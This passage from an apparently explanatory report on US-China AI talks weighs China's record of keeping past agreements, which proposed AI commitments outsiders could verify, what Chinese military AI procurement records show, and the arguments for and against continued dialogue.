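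In July 2025, China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. It has 29 founding members. Nothing China has announced suggests that the organization would test models or investigate incidents. Its main attractions so far are training and easier access to Chinese technology. It may still matter for safety if members adopt Chinese standards, because a Chinese rule on testing or on AI agents could then apply in many countries that have none. But the organization can't replace an agreement with the United States, because American companies build most of the strongest models.

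### How China has kept other agreements

China's record is mixed. These cases are some of the best documented, not a representative sample.

- Under the Montreal Protocol, China had to stop producing the ozone-destroying gas CFC-11 by 2010. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), using air samples from South Korea and Japan, found that eastern China accounted for 40 to 60 percent of a new rise in global emissions. Beijing cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell.
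- In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking. The security company FireEye (2016) found that intrusions by suspected Chinese groups had dropped from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. The fall began a year before the agreement, however, and by 2018 American officials said China was breaking it.
- In the 2020 trade deal China promised to buy specific amounts of American goods and services. It bought less than 60 percent of them. The pandemic explains part of the shortfall, but not all of it.
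- China has not ratified the nuclear test ban treaty but says it has not tested since 1996. In February 2026 American officials accused it of a secret test in 2020. The treaty's monitoring organisation said it had detected nothing consistent with one, though its sensors could miss a very small explosion.
- China has accepted regular inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997.

The newest case involves the same negotiators as the AI dialogue. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) reports that Bessent said in July he had told Beijing to fully meet its commitments on rare earths and farm goods. Sky News Arabia (2026) reports that in December Washington was still saying China had not eased rare-earth supplies as promised. China has extended its suspension of some export restrictions, so it seems to have complied in part.

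China, like many governments, seems to keep agreements best when outsiders can detect a breach and it gives up little by complying. The CFC case is encouraging because independent measurements led to a correction. The hacking case is less encouraging because outsiders could see that intrusions had fallen but couldn't tell whether the agreement was the reason. Chinese negotiators also have reason to doubt that the United States would stay in an agreement, since it left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and a missile treaty with Russia in 2019.

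### Which AI commitments outsiders could check

| Commitment | What outsiders could see | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Not to publish the weights of dangerous models | Whether weights appear online, and what the model can do | Copies given privately to an army or a partner |
| To publish safety tests before release | Whether a report exists, and for open models whether its results hold up | Unfavourable results that the company left out |
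| To cap the compute in a training run | Large data centres, their power use and legal chip imports | Smuggled chips, and runs spread over several sites |
| To warn about incidents | Incidents with a foreign victim | Incidents that stay inside a company |
| To limit AI that does AI research | Very little without inspectors | Most of the activity |
| To keep humans in military decisions | Almost nothing | Who decided, and how much time they had |

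The easiest commitments to check would affect the two countries unequally. A limit on open weights would mostly restrict Chinese companies, which publish more of their best models, while a cap on compute would mostly restrict American companies, which have much more of it. An agreement that included both might be easier to accept than either alone, though nobody seems to have officially proposed one.

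Inspectors could check the compute cap and the limit on automated research much better than satellites could, but they would need access to companies' most valuable secrets. The US government has not required such access from its own companies, so the Chinese government is unlikely to grant it to American inspectors soon.

The nuclear and military commitments are at the bottom of the table, although the presidents have discussed them most. They may still be useful, since officers who know their leader has made a promise may design systems and procedures to fit it. But giving an officer 60 seconds to approve a machine's recommendation would satisfy the wording of either commitment. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

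### What the Chinese army buys

Military purchasing records are among the few sources on how China's army uses AI. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a study from Georgetown's CSET, identified 343 AI contracts among published purchases from 2020. The contracts covered drones and other autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, maintenance, electronic warfare, target recognition and some support for commanders' decisions. A later CSET study examined 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024 and found that the suppliers included civilian companies and universities as well as state defence firms. In 2025 Reuters found about a dozen army tenders that mentioned DeepSeek.

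The procurement records show that the army wants AI to help it see, plan and act faster, as Liao describes. They also show that the army draws on the same companies that foreign safety researchers study, so an agreement about civilian models would affect the army too. But a tender describes what a unit hoped to buy, not whether the product worked, and secret purchases don't appear. The records also don't show whether a person must approve an attack, because software that recommends a target could have nearly the same contract description as software that fires on it. The purchases therefore neither confirm nor contradict what Bessent says Xi agreed to.

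### The case for talking and the case against

Supporters of talks mostly don't expect a treaty. Sam Bresnick of CSET told VOA that the realistic short-term goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be near the limit of what relations allow. He thinks dialogue could still help both governments understand the risks.

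The record supports the claim that talks provide information. At the Geneva talks, American officials learned how Beijing organised its side and how closely it linked AI to chip controls. The preparations for this autumn's talks showed that China wanted technical exchanges and was interested in penalties for failing to report. Outsiders could not have learned this from Xi's speeches. Talks also reveal a lack of interest, as they would if China sent only trade officials to a session on escaped agents.

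Opponents argue that Beijing will use talks to learn about American models, demand looser chip controls or keep Washington from acting. Semafor found both support and suspicion in each American party, and even some supporters were wary of trusting China. McGuire also noted that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to avoid limits that would hold it back. Part of the opponents' argument is supported by evidence that China raised chip controls in Geneva and has suspended talks over unrelated disputes, and that nearly three years of AI diplomacy have not produced a limit on any model.

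There is little evidence so far that the talks have hurt the United States much. Washington tightened its rules on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, while a session of the dialogue was still pending, and Trump has refused to share technology. The larger risk is that officials in either country will use the dialogue as a reason not to regulate their own companies. Trump opposed new guardrails before the dialogue existed, so the dialogue can't have caused his opposition. Opponents of the talks would have a much stronger case if Washington dropped or postponed a planned safety rule and cited the talks as the reason.
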